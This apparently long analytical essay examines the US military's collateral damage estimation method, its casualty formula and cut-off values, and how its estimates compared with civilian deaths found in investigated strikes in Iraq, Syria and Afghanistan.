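casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area likely to become casualties, and analysts can set it only to 1.0 or 0.25.

Suppose the apartment block measures 60 feet by 40 and has three floors. Its total floor area is 60 × 40 × 3, or 7,200 square feet. Half of it lies inside the circle, which makes 3,600 square feet affected. Suppose also that the table for the region gives 3 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 8 by night. (These densities are invented.) The analyst multiplies 3.6 by the density and then by the factor, and rounds any fraction up:

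| Casualty factor | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.8, so 11 casualties | 28.8, so 29 casualties |
| 0.25 | 2.7, so 3 casualties | 7.2, so 8 casualties |

The factor depends mainly on how close the building is. The analyst draws a second circle at half the radius. If any part of an occupied building falls inside this inner circle, the factor is 1.0, and the estimate treats everyone in the affected part of the building as a casualty. If the building touches only the outer ring, the factor is 0.25. The factor is always 1.0 for outdoor places, where people have less protection, and for dual-use targets, where people are inside the target itself.

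In the example from the start, the analyst expected eight casualties at night, which assumes that only the outer ring reaches the block. If the aimpoint were a metre closer, so that one corner of the block crossed into the inner circle, the estimate would jump from 8 to 29, even though little would have changed for the people inside. This happens because the table has no value between a quarter of the occupants and all of them. For the same reason, a small aimpoint offset can cut the casualty figure by almost three quarters while the block stays within the outer ring.

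The estimate for ten in the morning would fall to two casualties because of better information. The density tables have separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays, but not for a particular hour in a particular building. If observers found only 2 people per 1,000 square feet at that hour, the estimate would be 3.6 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.8, which rounds up to 2. The lower estimate is valid only while the observed density holds.

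When a strike affects several buildings, the analyst adds the separate results before rounding up. Two identical blocks at 7.2 casualties each would total 14.4, which rounds up to 15, whereas rounding each block first would give 16. The analyst includes human shields and the specialist agencies' estimates in the same total.

The total combines the dead and the injured. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use a general military definition of a casualty, plainly written with a unit's own soldiers in mind, that covers anyone "lost to the organization" through death, injury, illness or disappearance. An estimate of eight might mean eight deaths or eight people with injuries. The formula does not distinguish between the two, although a commander deciding whether the harm would be excessive would surely want to know which it was.

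### What the commander receives

The analyst compares the totals with the cut-off in the rules of engagement. If the casualty factor is 1.0 and the cut-off is 15, the daytime figure of 11 is below the cut-off and the night figure of 29 is above it, so the result is "CDE 5 Low" with the restriction "Day attack only". If all the figures exceeded the cut-off, the result would be "CDE 5 High", and the decision would normally go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

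With a factor of 0.25, both 3 and 8 are below the cut-off. The result is low again, but this time the procedure adds no restriction on timing. The duty to take precautions may still require the attacker to wait until morning, which would spare five people. A commander could draw that conclusion from the two figures in the full result, but not from the word "low" alone. The Joint Chiefs tell everyone involved in a strike to take all feasible precautions, but this is elsewhere in the instruction, and someone who forgets it can still complete the worksheet.

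In the appendix on level 5, the Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly leave proportionality out of the fifth question. They write that the casualty estimate answers the fourth and fifth questions, but they repeat only the part of the fifth about referring the decision to a higher commander. This may just be careless abridgement, since they state the full proportionality rule a few lines later. Still, the shorter version describes what analysts do at level 5, which is to compare a casualty figure with a cut-off.

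The final result is a short line giving the level, "low" or "high", the type of weapon, the restrictions and any casualty figures. The commander must also be told, in person or on the image, about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the mitigation techniques and how good the information is. The Joint Chiefs insist that nobody present the figures as a precise "casualty count". How closely the figures match the harm that follows is a separate question, and the formula leaves out some people, including unpredictable passers-by.

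### Measured, looked up or judged

Two analysts who disagree about an estimate will usually be disagreeing about the inputs. Those for the apartment block come from different places:

| Input | How the analyst gets it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from aimpoint to block | Measured on imagery | Circle reaches half the block |
| Length, width and floors | Measured or counted | 60 × 40 feet, three floors |
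| Collateral effects radius | Looked up by weapon, fuze and building type | Not given here |
| Type of construction | Judged, or entered as "unknown" | Determines the radius |
| Use of the building | Judged from imagery and intelligence | Apartments |
| Share of the building affected | Judged to the nearest 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Population density | Looked up, or replaced by observation | 3 by day, 8 by night |
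| Casualty factor | Fixed by rule from position, fuze and setting | 0.25 or 1.0 |
| Shielding | Judged by eye or modelled | None |

Some of these judgments hardly matter. If one analyst thinks that 50 per cent of the block is affected and another thinks 55, the night estimate at factor 1.0 goes from 29 to 32, which would change few commanders' decisions.

Shielding matters much more. If an analyst decides that a building between the target and the apartments would protect them, the analyst leaves the apartments out of the casualty calculation, and the estimate falls from 29 to 0. The type of construction can also have a large effect, because it changes the radius, which can move the block from the inner circle to the outer ring. The same block on the same night could therefore produce an estimate of 29, 8 or 0, depending on its exact position and on how the analyst judges shielding and construction.

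The figure at this stage still depends on a good deal of judgment, so it is hard to say that calculation has simply replaced it. Most of that judgment is the analyst's and concerns matters of fact, such as what a wall is made of.

### Estimates in the field

All of this takes time, and some targets will be gone in minutes. The Joint Chiefs expect a trained analyst in an operations centre to be able to work quickly, so a fleeting target doesn't always mean resorting to a field estimate from an observer, an air controller or the aircrew. Regional commanders decide who may make a field estimate, and the Joint Chiefs want it documented so that others can review it later.

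People in the field are not normally allowed to use level 4. This is sensible because level 4 requires someone to identify the construction of the surrounding buildings, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as slow and demanding even for analysts with good intelligence. Without level 4, a controller has to rely on the level 3 radii, which are designed to protect people in the open and are usually larger than those at level 4. A field estimate may therefore be more cautious than a formal one in this one respect.

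The greater danger lies in level 1. An analyst in an operations centre can consult the no-strike list, ask an imagery specialist whether anyone lives in a shed, and have plume modellers assess a chemical plant. An air controller under fire may have only a map, a radio and a view of one side of the building. A correct radius doesn't help if nobody has noticed the clinic inside it. Troops defending themselves may not have time even for a field estimate, and the Joint Chiefs say the method doesn't limit their right to self-defence.

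An observer at the scene, though, can see that the street has just filled with people, while a formal estimate from that morning may still assume it is empty. The Joint Chiefs call estimates "perishable" for this reason, and they let analysts replace the population density in the table with a current assessment from the commander on the ground.

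## How well estimates match the harm that follows

No government or researcher appears to have published a systematic comparison of casualty estimates with the casualties that followed. To make one, outsiders would need the estimates, which armed forces seldom release, and reliable counts of the dead and injured, which often don't exist. The public evidence consists of the method's list of what it excludes, investigations of strikes that went badly, and surveys that check official casualty counts. This evidence gives a fair idea of where the large errors come from, but it isn't enough to calculate an average error.

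### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the method's main exclusions in their 2015 instruction. The method assumes that the weapon and its guidance work and that the crew delivers it as planned. It leaves out people walking or driving past, unless analysts can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as ammunition or fuel at the target blowing up, because nobody can measure or predict them consistently. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat, open ground the dangerous distance can be significantly larger than the published radius, and desert, jungle or hard soil may also change it.

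Weapons such as tank guns, machine guns, and the rockets and cannon up to 105 mm that aircrews aim directly need no formal estimate. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger from these weapons comes from where the rounds land, not from the explosion. Commanders must still consider proportionality when they use them, but they do so without a numerical estimate.

Most of these omissions make the estimate too low. The formula has no term for an unexpected passer-by or a hidden store of ammunition, and either can only add to the harm. A bomb that fails to explode, however, may spare people.

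The casualty figure also leaves out people who suffer later because they have lost water, power or hospital care. If the target is a power station that supplies a hospital five miles away, the estimate covers the workers in the station but not the patients in the hospital.

The Joint Chiefs rate a strike "CDE 5 Low" if planners can't keep the weapon's effects away from a power line that supplies civilians and nothing else is at risk. In Gillard's reading of the law, the proportionality assessment should include foreseeable harm from the loss of power. That harm is hard to forecast because it depends on generators, repairs and the length of the power cut. But specialist agencies already forecast casualties from floods and toxic plumes, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the rating leaves out harm from power cuts.

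### Two snipers in al-Jadida

On 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers were firing at Iraqi troops from the second floor of a building in Mosul's al-Jadida district. A commander in the US-led coalition approved a strike with one 500-pound guided bomb. According to the official US account, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017), the commander chose a delayed fuze and expected the effects to stay on the second floor. Later engineering analysis found that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building. Instead the building collapsed, killing 101 civilians on the lower floors and four more next door.

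Isler, the Air Force general who led the investigation, concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had stored at the back of the second floor. The stored material amounted to more than four times the explosive in the bomb. Stored explosives had also multiplied the damage when Dutch aircraft hit a bomb factory in Hawija two years earlier. Investigators found chemical residues that this type of bomb doesn't leave, and a crater well away from where the bomb had entered. If the investigators were right, the planners had judged the bomb's own effects well enough. But the planners didn't know about the stored explosives, which the method excludes, or about the people there, even though the method is supposed to count them.

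Isler writes that the commander could not have predicted that civilians were there. Iraqi troops had watched the building for three days and seen no civilians enter. But coalition forces had seen Islamic State fighters driving families out of their homes in the district, and those families had to shelter somewhere. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the area for two days, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Pentagon investigation claims toll is result of secondary explosion*, so the lack of sightings was weak evidence that no civilians were inside. The official summary gives no casualty estimate and doesn't mention whether anyone made one.

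If the staff had known about 101 civilians spread evenly through the building, and had treated 20 per cent of it as affected, the formula with a casualty factor of 1.0 would have given 20.2, rounded up to 21 casualties. That is only about a fifth of the actual deaths, because the calculation would still have left out the explosives. Even so, 21 expected casualties for two snipers might well have led the commander to look for another way to deal with them. Knowing about the civilians would probably have mattered more than a better forecast of the blast.

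The death toll is in dispute. Isler could not determine what had happened to another 36 people who may have been there. Airwars (2022), a British monitoring group, has posted online a US military file that lists 61 deaths according to the Iraqi military, at least 137 bodies according to Iraqi civil defence, and between 230 and 520 deaths in the allegation the Americans were assessing. Anyone checking an estimate for this strike would first have to choose among these figures.

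### When the target is wrong

The snipers targeted in al-Jadida were there, but the Joint Chiefs noted in 2015 that most collateral damage incidents begin with a misidentified target. They cited "operational feedback" and gave no figures.

If staff mistake a family home for an enemy headquarters, they count the people inside as fighters, and the estimate covers only the neighbours. Even a perfect forecast of the harm to the neighbours is then no use for judging proportionality, because it leaves out the people most likely to die and because destroying the house brings no military advantage. Assuming a larger blast radius would correct neither the count of civilians in the house nor the expected military advantage.

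*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), published in The New York Times Magazine, investigates the case of Basim Razzo, an Iraqi. In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed his house in Mosul and his brother's next door, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Intelligence had described the houses as an Islamic State command centre. The source had apparently confused them with a nearby compound that the group had used briefly and then abandoned.

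A drone had filmed the property for 95 minutes, in short periods over three days. Analysts saw men opening a gate, which they considered typical of a headquarters. They saw no weapons, but noted that Islamic State fighters avoided displaying them. They also saw no women or children outdoors, but women in the city rarely left home under Islamic State rule, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. Little footage other than children playing in the garden seems likely to have changed the analysts' minds.

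Khan (2021), in the New York Times article *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, found more such mistakes in the US military's own files, which contain more than 1,300 assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. In Ramadi, US forces struck a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. A military review found that the object was a child. In west Mosul, an aircraft hit a suspected car bomb, but the car was carrying a family fleeing the fighting. The strike killed the parents, their two children and three other civilians.

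The largest error in these examples was at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet that US special operations forces bombed in July 2016. They reported killing 85 fighters at three "staging areas". But they had hit houses where local people were sheltering for the night, and more than 120 villagers died, according to *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*, The Press Democrat's reprint of the Times article. The forces' report repeated the original misidentification, so nobody could have discovered the mistake from it. The archive covers only strikes that prompted a report of civilian harm, so it is more useful for studying how identification fails than for estimating how often it does.

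On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone crew searching for a car bomb struck a white Toyota in Kabul. The missile killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. US officials at first said that secondary explosions showed the car had carried a bomb, but they said so before anyone had properly examined the evidence. The investigators at al-Jadida, by contrast, had chemical residues and a displaced crater to support their account of a secondary explosion. Less than three weeks after the Kabul strike, US officials admitted that it had been a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said reviewed the strike for the Pentagon and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch.

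### What reporters found on the ground

Investigations of individual strikes can't establish how often attacks kill civilians. To estimate that, Khan and Gopal visited all 103 sites that aircraft had struck during Islamic State's rule in the centres of Shura and Qaiyara and the Aden neighbourhood of Mosul, in northern Iraq. They interviewed witnesses, searched the debris for bomb fragments, compared satellite images and checked each allegation with local officials.

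About one strike in five had killed a civilian. This was 31 times the rate acknowledged by the coalition, which had admitted civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

Iraqi aircraft had also bombed these areas, so the reporters asked US Air Force analysts to compare the sites with the coalition's strike log. Thirty sites lay within 50 metres of a recorded strike, and six of those strikes had killed at least 21 civilians in total. At a looser limit of 600 metres, 65 sites matched, and 15 of those strikes had killed at least 54 civilians in total. At either limit, about one in five of the matched strikes had killed civilians.

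The factor of 31 may overstate the gap, because it compares three built-up areas with strikes across all of Iraq, some of which presumably hit open country. But the sample also left out western Mosul, which may have suffered the most civilian deaths. Only a very large difference between the sampled areas and the rest of Iraq would explain the whole gap.

The survey tests what the coalition admitted after its strikes but not its earlier predictions, so a strike that killed three civilians may have had an estimate of zero, three or ten. The reporters also tried to work out why each deadly strike had taken place. In about a third of cases, civilians seemed to have died because they were near an Islamic State target. Those are the cases where a better radius or density table might have helped. In about half, the reporters could find no such target nearby.

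One of those strikes killed five members of a family near the Qaiyara rail yard. An informant had seen a mortar under some trees and reported its position, but the mortar was gone by the time the coalition acted. A target that has been moved can be hard to find months later, so some of the other strikes may also have relied on information that was out of date rather than false.

RAND researchers reached a similar view of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria. They said the major causes of civilian casualties were conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). They did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war.

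### Checking the estimate afterwards

In principle, the armed forces can learn from these errors, because analysts are supposed to assess the collateral damage after a strike and compare it with the estimate. This step was optional until the Joint Chiefs required it in 2019, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study that Congress ordered. The researchers interviewed more than 80 officials, military personnel and aid workers and examined the military's own casualty assessments.

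The researchers found that the military has trouble detecting civilian harm. Video from the air can't show bodies under a collapsed roof. They cite a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which video reviews had missed the civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. The coalition had few troops on the ground in Iraq and Syria, so site visits like the two at al-Jadida were rare.

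This blind spot affects both the estimate made before a strike and the damage assessment made after it. A drone that records nobody entering a building before the strike won't record anyone under the rubble afterwards. An estimate of zero civilian casualties may therefore match an assessment of zero even though both are wrong.

An internal Pentagon review, which McNerney and colleagues cite, found that military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of 191 confirmed incidents in the campaign against Islamic State. Yet outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the military recognised between 2015 and 2017. If the two figures cover the same incidents, those that only outsiders reported involved, on average, about ten times as many casualties as the others. The researchers explain that the military is good at noticing a few people hurt in the open or in a vehicle,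 but worse at detecting casualties in buildings, where a single strike can kill dozens.

The estimate and the later assessment also measure different things. The estimate includes everyone likely to be killed or injured in the affected area, while the assessment covers damage outside the target's boundary. At al-Jadida, if staff had drawn that boundary around the building, a literal reading of the assessment's definition would include the four deaths next door and leave out the 101 inside. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give a meaningful measure of the estimate's error.

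When an outside report arrives, the military may reject it. Officially, a report is credible if it is more likely than not that civilians were killed or injured. But McNerney and colleagues found that officials often wanted positive proof from military sources, especially for strikes on buildings. After a strike on a school in Raqqa in March 2017, officials dismissed reports of civilian deaths because no military photo or video confirmed them. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission later interviewed local people and found that civilians had been living there.

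Khan and Gopal found a similar refusal in Mosul, where they determined that a coalition strike on an electrical substation had killed at least 18 civilians. The coalition had found "insufficient evidence" of harm, although videos of wounded children were on YouTube. The coalition's log was also unreliable. It placed the nearest strike 600 metres from a water plant in Qaiyara, but the coalition's own video showed a direct hit.

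For 2019, the US military counted 21 civilian deaths from its operations in Syria, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118. In Afghanistan it counted 108, while an outside estimate was 559. The outside figures may also contain errors, since monitors who rely on news reports and social media can't see the strike logs. But anyone who checked collateral damage estimates against the military's counts would probably conclude that the estimates needed little correction.

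Sometimes the records needed for a comparison don't exist or are hard to get. Staff planned deliberate strikes with a full estimate, but a strike in defence of troops under fire might not have one, and officials had the most trouble finding video of those strikes. People typed some strike records by hand. When the coalition replaced the system that stored its videos, one official had to fly to another country to fetch a copy of the old database. McNerney told Army Times that even the Joint Staff had trouble getting data (*Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a 'hot mess'*, 2022).

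Few people saw the lessons that did emerge. Those involved in an incident often never read the investigation, so an analyst whose estimate was badly wrong might not have found out why. *The Civilian Casualty Files* (Khan, 2021) reports that officials admitted they had not analysed the casualty files together to look for patterns. In January 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a plan that was to include standard ways of collecting this information and learning from it, according to InterAction's *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022).

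### Is the method conservative?

The Pentagon defends the estimation process as rigorous and told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. The Joint Chiefs call the estimates a "conservative characterization" of the risk. That is fair in some respects, because the rounded-up radii, the cautious assumption about guidance and the casualty factor of 1.0 all tend to raise the estimate.

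None of the well-documented cases here proves that an estimated damage radius was too small. At al-Jadida, investigators concluded that the bomb itself would have done limited damage, but staff didn't know who and what was inside the building. In the Razzo, Tokhar and Kabul strikes, staff were wrong about the target itself. A larger radius might protect neighbours, but it doesn't correct the mistake of identifying a civilian as a fighter.

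The Joint Chiefs also forbid using the method for live-fire training, because it accepts more risk than they would allow in an exercise. The method is therefore conservative by the standards of war. That may be the right standard, but a commander who is told the method is "conservative" without this explanation could easily expect it to accept less risk than it does.

The cases can't show that estimates are too low on average, because reporters and investigators are unlikely to examine a strike that was estimated to cause eight casualties but harmed nobody. The method may well overestimate the harm from most strikes and still fail to predict the worst disasters.

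Collateral damage estimates are more useful for comparing weapons than for supporting a claim that a strike will harm nobody. If the analyst has the number of residents wrong, the mistake affects the estimates for a large bomb and a small one alike, so the comparison between them may still be sound. A commander who receives an estimate of zero needs to know who identified the target, how long observers have watched the building, and whether they could have seen anyone inside.

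## How a casualty threshold decides who approves a strike

Until 2018, the US military also used the casualty estimate to decide who could approve a strike. A threshold called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) separated the strikes a field commander could approve from those that normally went to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those two officials also set the number in the rules of engagement or other guidance for each operation. If they had given no guidance, a regional commander could set one. Adams (2017), a US military officer, describes the cut-off as the maximum within a decision-maker's authority. It worked rather like a bank manager's lending limit, which determines whether a loan needs head office's approval but not whether the loan is sound.

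### One building, three cut-offs

Take the apartment block again, with a casualty factor of 1.0, so that the estimate is 11 casualties by day and 29 by night. The result depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Result | Who could approve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | "5 High" | Secretary of Defense or President, unless they had delegated the power |
| 15 | "5 Low, day attack only" | Field commander, for a daytime strike |
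| 30 | "5 Low" | Field commander, at any hour |

The bomb, the building and the residents are the same in every row, and only the casualty cut-off in the rules of engagement changes. A strike rated "low" at level 5 can therefore still be expected to cause many casualties. A strike expected to kill or injure 29 people is "low" if the cut-off is 30, while one expected to injure a single person is "high" if the cut-off is zero.

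No one can work out the cut-off from the label either. *Targeting*, a set of teaching slides (Van Hoofstat, 2017), gives the example of a headquarters with an estimate of 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, marked for attack at night only. If the example follows the US rule, the cut-off could be anything from 12 to 249.

Analysts applied the cut-off only at level 5. Even when it was zero, a strike rated low at an earlier level passed automatically, although that rating allows for some risk of serious wounds. At level 5, a cut-off of zero was very strict because analysts round fractions up. An estimate of 0.2 casualties became one, and the strike went up the chain of command.

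The cut-off also applied to one target at a time. If strikes on the enemy's four command posts were each estimated to cause 10 casualties, a field commander with a cut-off of 15 could approve all four, with 40 expected casualties, without higher approval. Nothing prompted the commander to add up the harm, even if the case for the strikes rested on their combined advantage.

### How a strike went up

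The Sensitive Target Approval and Review process was the formal way to refer a strike to Washington. A target was "sensitive" if the likely civilian harm, political consequences or other adverse effects exceeded limits that the rules of engagement normally set in advance. Every "5 High" target was sensitive, but a target with a low casualty estimate could be too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a strike so close to a border that planners can't keep the weapon's effects on one side. A strike that might release a toxic plume could also require this review.

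Defense Daily reports that, for a strike above the cut-off, the field commander might have to appeal to the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the President, depending on the operation.

Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) describes how this worked before the invasion of Iraq. A senior official at US Central Command, which ran the war, recalled that staff briefed a list of 24 to 28 targets with high collateral damage estimates "all the way to Bush". The President learned what each target was for and how many civilian casualties to expect even in the best circumstances. Planners had started with more than 11,000 aimpoints, discarded many, and found ways to reduce the harm at others. US forces eventually hit twenty of the targets on the list.

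A president can study 28 aimpoints but not 11,000, which is a good argument for having some kind of threshold. But sending strikes to the President delays them and, as Adams points out, moves approval far beyond the commanders with immediate tactical control. The President may understand better than they do how a massacre would affect the war, but is unlikely to know whether the street outside the command post is empty.

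### Half of the fifth question

The fifth question is whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher commander, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeat only the second part in their appendix on level 5. The two parts can have different answers. Three casualties may be excessive if the enemy has probably abandoned the command post, but under a cut-off of 15 nobody would have to refer the strike to a higher commander. If a strike would stop a missile attack on a city, forty casualties may not be excessive, but a higher commander would still have to decide. An analyst with a worksheet can answer only the question about referral.

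Elsewhere in the instruction, the Joint Chiefs call the cut-off "the primary decision aid" at level 5. Their quick guide to the method ends by comparing the casualty estimate with the cut-off, and has no step for deciding whether the harm is excessive. One of the listed training tasks is for students to explain how a "5 Low" and a "5 High" result each address proportionality, which seems to assume that they do.

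The Joint Chiefs do not appear to have wanted the cut-off to replace the legal judgment. They wrote the appendix for analysts, who don't make that judgment, and they warn that operational objectives, the law of war and other factors may outweigh the estimate. In its 2009 briefing, the Joint Staff likewise told commanders to conduct "a proper proportionality analysis". Staff still received a worksheet for referring strikes and only a reminder to weigh proportionality, probably because referral is easier to turn into a procedure.

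### Where the number came from

Before September 2001, proportionality was "largely a judgment call", according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who told Defense Daily how the limits began. The regional commander, or sometimes a tank crew or a pilot, made the call.

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, Gersten was running the cell that operated Predator drones. An armed Predator found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking to his car in Kandahar. The air commander wanted to fire, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans lost track of him.

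Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. According to Gersten, a commander with a limit of six who saw four people near the target could go ahead, and the lawyers would have to stand down. The limits were supposed to end arguments over strikes, which people thousands of miles away had been able to join because drone video let them watch the scene.

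This is one participant's account, given about two decades later, and Gersten clearly had little patience with the lawyers. But if it is right, the limit began as a way to let commanders strike. A limit of six allows a strike to go ahead without anyone finding out whether four people are bodyguards or civilians, which was the question the lawyer had raised.

According to a New York Times report from July 2003, reposted by the campaign group CASI, by the 2003 invasion of Iraq air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon at the time, remembers a slightly lower threshold. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up*, he says that up to 29 deaths in a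 strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", while 30 meant going to Rumsfeld or President Bush.

The Times report uses the figure of 30 for deaths, while Human Rights Watch uses it for casualties, which would normally include the injured. This matters more than the difference between 29 and 30, because a strike that kills 25 people may injure many others.

The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider, calls the higher approval "pretty much pro forma". That may be true, but the perfect approval record doesn't prove it. Planners presumably didn't submit strikes they expected Rumsfeld to refuse, and the Central Command official's account suggests that they had already dropped or changed many targets. Anyone trying to tell automatic approval from careful preparation would need to see the strikes that planners never sent him.

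Two attacks on Iraqi leaders illustrate how much harm could fall below the limit. In April 2003, US aircraft bombed a house in Basra to kill General Ali Hassan al-Majid and another in Baghdad to kill Saddam Hussein. Both men survived. Human Rights Watch found that the Basra attack killed seventeen civilians and reports an estimated eighteen deaths in Baghdad. It doesn't give the casualty estimates made before the strikes, so it isn't clear who had to approve them. But if the limit counted deaths, even a perfect forecast would have been too low to require Rumsfeld's approval for either strike.

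The limits used in Afghanistan are less well documented, but the principle was the same. In Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007), an official named Crowder says the number of expected casualties "will determine who the approval authority is". By 2011, according to Defense Daily, the limits were known as NCVs.

In the campaign against Islamic State, the value for most targets was zero until officials relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. Gersten, who had become a deputy commander of the campaign, says that the value was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Whoever set these values therefore made a rough judgment about what each kind of target was worth before anyone knew which building a particular target would be in.

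The zero-casualty threshold wasn't much of an obstacle for Gersten. He recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to go up to 15. Gersten says Austin always agreed and told him to do what he thought best. Having to call Austin may have encouraged Gersten to think harder about the strike. But if Austin always trusted Gersten's judgment, the referral itself added little scrutiny.

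### After 2018

A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the military dropped the cut-off values because it had not found them "either effective or useful". When Austin became defence secretary, officials and campaigners were still discussing whether to bring them back.

Garlasco says that civilian harm mitigation has replaced the casualty cut-off. Mitigation is a cycle of training, planning, tracking and investigating casualties, making amends and learning from mistakes. It covers much more than a cut-off did, but Garlasco's description includes no point at which a commander must send a strike to someone more senior. US targeting doctrine from 2018 rules out making that decision solely by a numeric process, which leaves it to the rules of engagement and commanders' judgment.

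Little is public about how this works in practice. The Joint Targeting School's 2026 syllabus refers to the July 2024 edition of the method. It allots three hours to casualty analysis, more than to any other lesson, and students still use a casualty estimation worksheet. It doesn't mention a cut-off or explain who approves a strike. If later editions have no cut-off, they must either define "5 High" differently or drop it. Outsiders can't tell what number of expected casualties, if any, now requires approval from Washington.

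### Does a limit become an allowance?

Some legal scholars argue that a cut-off distorts judgment even if everyone knows it isn't a legal standard. They fear that under a limit of 30, commanders will come to see 29 casualties as routine. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, where people's later judgments shift towards the first number they see. In a well-known experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

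The critics also worry that a planner whose estimate is already below the cut-off will stop looking for ways to reduce it, although the duty to take precautions still applies.

Geoffrey Corn, a retired US Army lawyer who served as the Army's senior law-of-war adviser, disagrees about what the number means. He thinks the cut-off marks the point at which a commander must refer the decision upward and was never meant to define how much harm is lawful. He has also disputed a New York Times analysis of Israel's rules of engagement. *Geoffrey Corn Weighs in On Civilian Harm Mitigation*, part of an earlier exchange about an Army manual, makes the related point that commanders can't adjust their legal obligations as they can adjust doctrine.

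The 2015 instruction supports Corn. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the method can accommodate policy limits stricter than the law, and that nothing in it changes a commander's legal rights or obligations. But this doesn't answer the critics, because their claim is about how people behave. Commanders may know that the threshold isn't a test of proportionality and still judge proportionality less carefully when a strike's casualty estimate falls below it.

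Gersten's story about the conference and Garlasco's memory of 29 deaths as "not a problem" suggest that some people treated the number as an allowance. But they are only two witnesses, and Garlasco was talking about a strike on Saddam Hussein, for whom a commander might have accepted 29 deaths even if there had been no cut-off. The wheel-of-fortune experiment shows that anchoring happens, but its volunteers were guessing at a fact they didn't know, whereas officers have training, legal advice and responsibility for the result. No published experiment seems to have compared officers' decisions on the same strike under different cut-offs.

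Strike records could provide a different test. If the cut-off affected planning, the records should contain many casualty estimates just below it and few just above. Some of that clustering might come from planners choosing a smaller bomb to avoid a referral, which would be welcome, and some from analysts choosing whichever assumptions kept the decision in the field, which would be worrying. Investigators would have to read the individual files to tell these apart.

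If anchoring is real, it should also work in the other direction, so that a cut-off of zero makes even one casualty seem serious. Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars told Defense Daily that there is "strong evidence" that lower values lead to better outcomes for civilians. His claim is plausible but hard to prove from the campaign against Islamic State, because officials relaxed the limits during the battle for Mosul, and fighting in a crowded city would have killed more civilians under any rule. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defends the cut-off, saying it forces officials to discuss, before they enter a conflict, how much civilian harm they are prepared to accept.

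David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires. He argues that it prolongs the war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His objection would be strong against a ban on strikes with any expected casualties, but the zero limit only required higher approval for them. Gersten could get that approval with a phone call, although he says discussions took hours when there was time.

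Garlasco's more basic objection is that the estimates were too unreliable to compare with any limit. He says his team relied on old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and that he has not seen the Pentagon check its predictions against the actual deaths. Small differences in an analyst's judgment can also decide who approves a strike. Analysts could reach night estimates of 29, 8 or 0 for the apartment block, and under a cut-off of 10, only the estimate of 29 would have sent the strike to the Secretary of Defense for approval.

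## Weighing counted harm against uncounted military advantage

The commander deciding whether to bomb the command post receives an estimate of eight casualties, which a trained analyst produced using a set of tables and a five-level procedure. The case for the strike is a paragraph in the target file explaining what the post does and how destroying it would help. The target list also gives the post a priority, perhaps above a fuel depot, but the commander can't tell from that ranking how much more the post matters, or how many civilian casualties would be too many.

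Military lawyers know about this imbalance. According to Gisel, the experts at the 2016 meeting in Quebec considered the process well established only for harm. For military advantage, they mainly suggested rules about who should decide, such as leaving a strategic advantage to a strategic-level commander. In *'Excessive' ambiguity*, Wright (2012) draws on his time as legal adviser to a division headquarters in Iraq. He calls the five-level method useful but says it does not settle the central question for lawyers, which is what counts as excessive.

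### Two opposite predictions

Commanders may give the collateral damage estimate more weight than the military advantage because the estimate looks precise, a superior can check it later, and a vague paragraph about the advantage is hard to weigh against it. But they may be just as likely to exaggerate the advantage until it justifies any estimate, since nothing limits how important they can make a target sound.

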